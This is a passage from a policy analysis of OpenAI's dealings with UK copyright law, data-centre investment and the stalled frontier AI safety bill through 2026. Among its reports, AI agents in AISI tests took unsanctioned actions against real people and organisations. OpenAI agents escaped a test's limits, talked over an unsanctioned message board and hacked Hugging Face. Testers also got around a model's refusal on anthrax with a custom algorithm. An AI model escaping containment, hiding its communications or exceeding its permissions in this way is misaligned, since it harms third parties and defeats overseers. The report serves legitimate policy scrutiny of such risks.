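Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. She held that the model, Stable Diffusion, "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's photographs, as quoted in Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. On her reading, a developer can use infringing copies to make a model without the model itself becoming an infringing copy. Getty's only success was a limited one on trade marks.

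OpenAI was not a party, but the ruling could benefit it considerably. If the same reasoning applies to its models, OpenAI can train them abroad and import them into the UK without the import infringing copyright. That would give it much of what it wanted from Option 2, provided it keeps training elsewhere. The facts about its own models might be less favourable, given the Munich court's findings in the GEMA case.

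The ruling also shows the limits of Kidron's proposal. Under 49D, copyright owners would have learned which works a developer had used and how it had obtained them. Getty's difficulty was that the copying took place outside the UK. Disclosure might have helped a British photographer negotiate a licence or sue in America, but it would not have made training abroad unlawful under UK law.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. She called the dispute "a pure question of law" on which reasonable lawyers might disagree, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and Getty asked the court to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

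According to Popple and Acton (2026), the appeal depends on what "infringing copy" means, and probably on what counts as an "article". The court will not reconsider whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of Getty's pictures, so Getty has to show that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of anything. If Getty succeeds, developers that trained abroad on unlicensed works could face claims for distributing their models in the UK. The court will not decide whether training in the UK requires a licence.

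In June 2026, Getty announced a licensing deal with OpenAI that covers the display of its images, according to *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026).

### Stargate UK and the investment argument

OpenAI had told ministers that investment goes where copyright law clearly allows training. Its British data centre project, Stargate UK, is a partial test of that claim. OpenAI announced the project in September 2025 with the chip maker Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale. They planned to install 8,000 AI chips at sites in north-east England, and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

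Three months earlier, Parliament had passed the Data Act without a new copyright exception. OpenAI was still willing to announce a large British investment under the copyright law it had criticised, although it may have hoped that ministers would soon change that law.

On 9 April 2026, three weeks after the government's report, OpenAI paused its Stargate UK data centre project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but gave no timetable. The statement does not mention copyright, though The Next Web took "regulation" to mean copyright rules.

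The timing fits that reading if OpenAI had been counting on a broad exception, but the copyright statute did not change between September and April. The one important change was the Getty ruling, which made it safer to bring a model trained abroad into the UK. A data centre can also make money by running finished models, which does not require copying training data in Britain. Bloomberg instead linked the pause to OpenAI reining in its spending plans before an expected stock market listing.

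The energy problem is easier to confirm because Microsoft had it too. Microsoft left a British data centre project in October 2026 over electricity delays, Patrizio (2026) reports in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI's plans had advanced. The Guardian found that the company had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). If the commitment was that weak, the announcement and the pause are both weak evidence of whether copyright deters investment. Copyright may matter more to where OpenAI trains its models than to where it builds data centres, and the AI minister has said that copyright law prevents frontier training in the UK.

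Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, responded to the pause by accusing Labour of "courting big tech headlines" while neglecting the conditions that attract investment, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). The government replied that it was still working with OpenAI to expand computing capacity. Neither Spencer nor the government explained which regulation OpenAI had in mind. It could include the binding safety rules that Labour had promised, as well as copyright.

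## The frontier AI bill and OpenAI's position, July 2024 to December 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a group that plainly included OpenAI. The King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, said more vaguely that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

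That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) already let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models by voluntary agreement. Kyle wanted to make those agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, but no law followed.

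### Two years of delay

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make the UK less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported a second delay, of about a year. Kyle now planned a wider bill for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety.

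Peers were holding up the Data Bill over copyright, so the promise of a later bill gave ministers a reason to keep copyright out of the Data Bill. But the promise also tied the safety rules to a much harder dispute, which ministers still had not settled when they published their copyright report in March 2026.

OpenAI took no known public position on either delay. In its 2023 evidence to the House of Lords, it had neither asked for a safety statute nor opposed one.

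Pressure for the bill came from Parliament instead. In December 2025, more than 100 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to keep its promise (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). The new session began in 2026 without a bill. On 4 June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer said this was because the UK feared holding back growth and cited Europe as a warning.

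*'Phenomenal waste of time'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and decided to abolish the technology department. Kyle had led that department when he promised the bill. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) says Burnham "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government". Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, attended Cabinet but worked across the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department.

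### The memorandum and voluntary testing

While the bill was delayed, the government made non-binding agreements with OpenAI. On 21 July 2025 Kyle and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed to look for uses of OpenAI's models in public services, explore investment in British AI infrastructure, and share more technical information with AISI. The memorandum did not commit the government to buy anything.

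Critics worried mainly about public data. Martha Dark, who runs the campaign group Foxglove, said the government held data that would be enormously valuable to OpenAI for training ChatGPT, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*. The technology department replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited earlier public procurement failures such as the Horizon scandal, in which faulty Post Office software led to wrongful convictions.

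The memorandum also made OpenAI a partner of the department that had promised to regulate it. That is an awkward position for a regulator, but there is no evidence that the deal delayed the bill, which ministers had already postponed twice.

AISI's testing is the more substantial arrangement. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused to list the ingredients, they turned to a custom algorithm. AISI also tests whether models can break into computer systems. It found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026).

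AISI said in a statement that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*. Testing by a public body can evidently create risks, and making it compulsory by law would not remove them.

The main weakness of the voluntary system is that AISI cannot make a company act on a bad result. If AISI found that a new model gave useful help with anthrax, it could tell OpenAI, which would have good reasons to fix the problem. But AISI could not order the company to delay the release, and OpenAI could decline to submit its next model.

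### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the breach on 4 September, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

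The breach is difficult for the voluntary system to deal with because it happened during testing. A rule requiring safety checks only before a product went on sale might not have prevented it.

Other events added to the pressure that month. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) cites reports that agents built by American laboratories had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. It also cites the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who thought AI companies were failing to act responsibly.

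The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence. According to its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee might ask whether the law should require safety testing before release or let companies decide whether a model needs it. It might also ask whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model and signs that people were losing control of it.

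### What OpenAI told MPs in October 2026

Two former OpenAI researchers spoke on the first panel of the hearing on 13 October. Daniel Kokotajlo said that he had felt pressure to "mince my words" in public and that some internal research and forecasts were blocked from release, according to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. Steven Adler, who had left in late 2024, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left.

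Their evidence matters to the argument about voluntary rules, which depend on companies reporting their own problems candidly. But it comes from people who left unhappy, and it describes OpenAI as it was some time ago.

Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, appeared an hour later. He sat with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic urged MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that credits Wired.

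The Ukrainian report does not name any measure that either company supported. It shows that OpenAI favoured some kind of regulation, but not that Duff Gordon endorsed compulsory testing before release, mandatory incident reporting or a separate British statute. Support for regulation can also mean support for an international agreement or for a law that another country has already passed.

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", but did not say which companies disagreed or what they disagreed about. He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act.

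### The request to Congress and the ten gaps

OpenAI had been much more specific in the United States a month earlier. On 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the requests:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
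- stronger cybersecurity requirements
- clear rules on incident reporting
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- mandatory evaluations of alignment that a model must pass through before deployment

OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one on independent evaluation and one on standards for auditors. It hoped that states would build a common baseline for Congress to adopt later.

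The headline of Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes this as a reversal. That description has some basis in California, where Stanciuc notes that OpenAI had pushed to toughen a law it originally opposed. It fits Britain less well, because OpenAI had no public record of opposing a safety statute there.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law. The table compares these gaps with OpenAI's requests to Congress, as Stanciuc reports them.

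| Gap in the UK framework | OpenAI's position in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Not addressed | OpenAI wants rules based on capability, but the list does not define an acceptable level of risk. |
| Legal powers to obtain access to models | Not addressed | Common testing protocols do not by themselves let a government demand a model. |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Supported | OpenAI asked for independent-assessment protocols. |
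| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Supported in part | Monitoring and notice of evaded controls would help, but the list includes no limits on training or internal use. |
| Safety evidence before release | Supported | OpenAI asked for mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment. |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Supported | OpenAI asked for clear reporting rules and written notice of evaded controls. |
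| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Not addressed | The list does not give any authority the power to withdraw a model. |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Not addressed | The list does not cover models that anyone can download and keep. |
| Liability and redress | Not addressed | The list does not include compensation for people harmed by a model. |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not addressed | The list does not mention employees who report dangers. |

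OpenAI supported three of the ten measures and part of a fourth, and opposed none. On the reported evidence from the October hearing alone, every row would be marked "not addressed", because a general call for regulation does not commit the company to any of the measures. Its closest earlier statement in Britain was in 2023, when it supported testing by independent experts but did not say that the law should require it.

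The measures OpenAI supported are mostly procedures for a developer to follow. Several of the others would let somebody else act against the developer, by allowing regulators to demand access or stop a release, victims to sue, or employees to go to the authorities. This pattern is consistent with Stanciuc's claim that a company asking for regulation usually wants to be regulated "in a particular way". But OpenAI wrote its list for Congress two months before the British committee reported, so its silence on a measure does not show that it opposed it.

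The effect of the requirement would depend on who decided whether a model had passed the evaluation before deployment. If a regulator decided, OpenAI would in effect have accepted a power to stop new releases. If the company made that decision itself, the requirement would be closer to a legal duty to keep testing its own models as it already does.

The committee also wanted more than procedures, and thought the UK might need to combine five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. OpenAI's requests fit mainly within the first. A duty to prevent harm would be more demanding, because a developer could complete every required test and still be held responsible for harm its model caused.

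### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In November 2025, ministers introduced another bill that might close some of these gaps. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was meant to update the security rules for essential services. As introduced, it extended those rules to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, and tightened the deadlines for reporting serious cyber incidents.

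Such rules could apply if an AI agent attacked a British service. If an agent broke into a company that runs a hospital's computers, the company would have to report the break-in. A breach like the one at Hugging Face also raises the question of what the agent's developer must disclose, and to whom.

After the October hearing, the Business Committee said it would assess the new protections proposed in the cyber bill against the evidence on safety testing and incident reporting. Five weeks later, it still concluded that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and counted mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps. The committee evidently did not regard the bill as a substitute for a frontier AI law. OpenAI has made no known public comment on the cyber bill.

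### The government's case against a separate law

Ministers at first left open the possibility of legislation. In September a spokesperson warned against assuming that current rules would "always be sufficient" as AI advances, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

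Narayan was less open to the idea at the Labour conference soon afterwards. Breese reports that he said the UK had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that copies without permission risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought the minister was really describing how difficult and expensive it would be to license enough data.

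Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not support Narayan's case for doing without a bill, because OpenAI can train a model in the US and offer it to British users, and an agent running abroad can attack a British computer. If copyright is what keeps frontier training out of the UK, granting OpenAI's request for a broad copyright exception would also remove one of his two reasons.

Burnham made a better argument, that the problem is international. He told his party conference that he would use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. On 30 November he told senior MPs that nations should agree that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI had just warned him in a letter that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", and said it was highly uncertain whether AI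 could eventually do this without people (quoted in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

The Business Committee wanted an international convention too, and acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. It disagreed with ministers about what to do in the meantime. A G20 code could take years and might not bind anyone, but a domestic law passed first would give the UK something to propose to other countries.

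On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further than Narayan. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed a law on frontier AI, and that no country could pass such a law on its own, Constantin reports. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

Ministers had heard a similar warning in 2025, when OpenAI told the government that developers might "deprioritize" the British market if copyright disclosure rules went too far. On safety, however, Reynolds was rejecting a duty close to one that OpenAI had asked Congress to impose three months earlier. It would be odd for the company to abandon a large market over a requirement it wanted at home. It might still object to a second set of tests with different standards, and the UK is a much smaller market than the US.

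The EU's binding rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI still offers ChatGPT there, although developers have released some features later in Europe than elsewhere. A British law might therefore cause delays more often than withdrawal.

Officials worried more narrowly that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator. This is the stronger form of the argument, because if OpenAI responded to a testing law by withholding a model from Britain, AISI might never examine it, while criminals abroad could still use it against British targets. The committee wanted to replace voluntary access with a legal power, but that power would work only on companies that still wanted to do business in the UK.

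Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Baroness Kidron's disclosure amendments had relied on the same principle. Whether setting such terms would work depends on how much the British market is worth to each developer. OpenAI is not known to have said that it would withhold a model over a safety-testing law.
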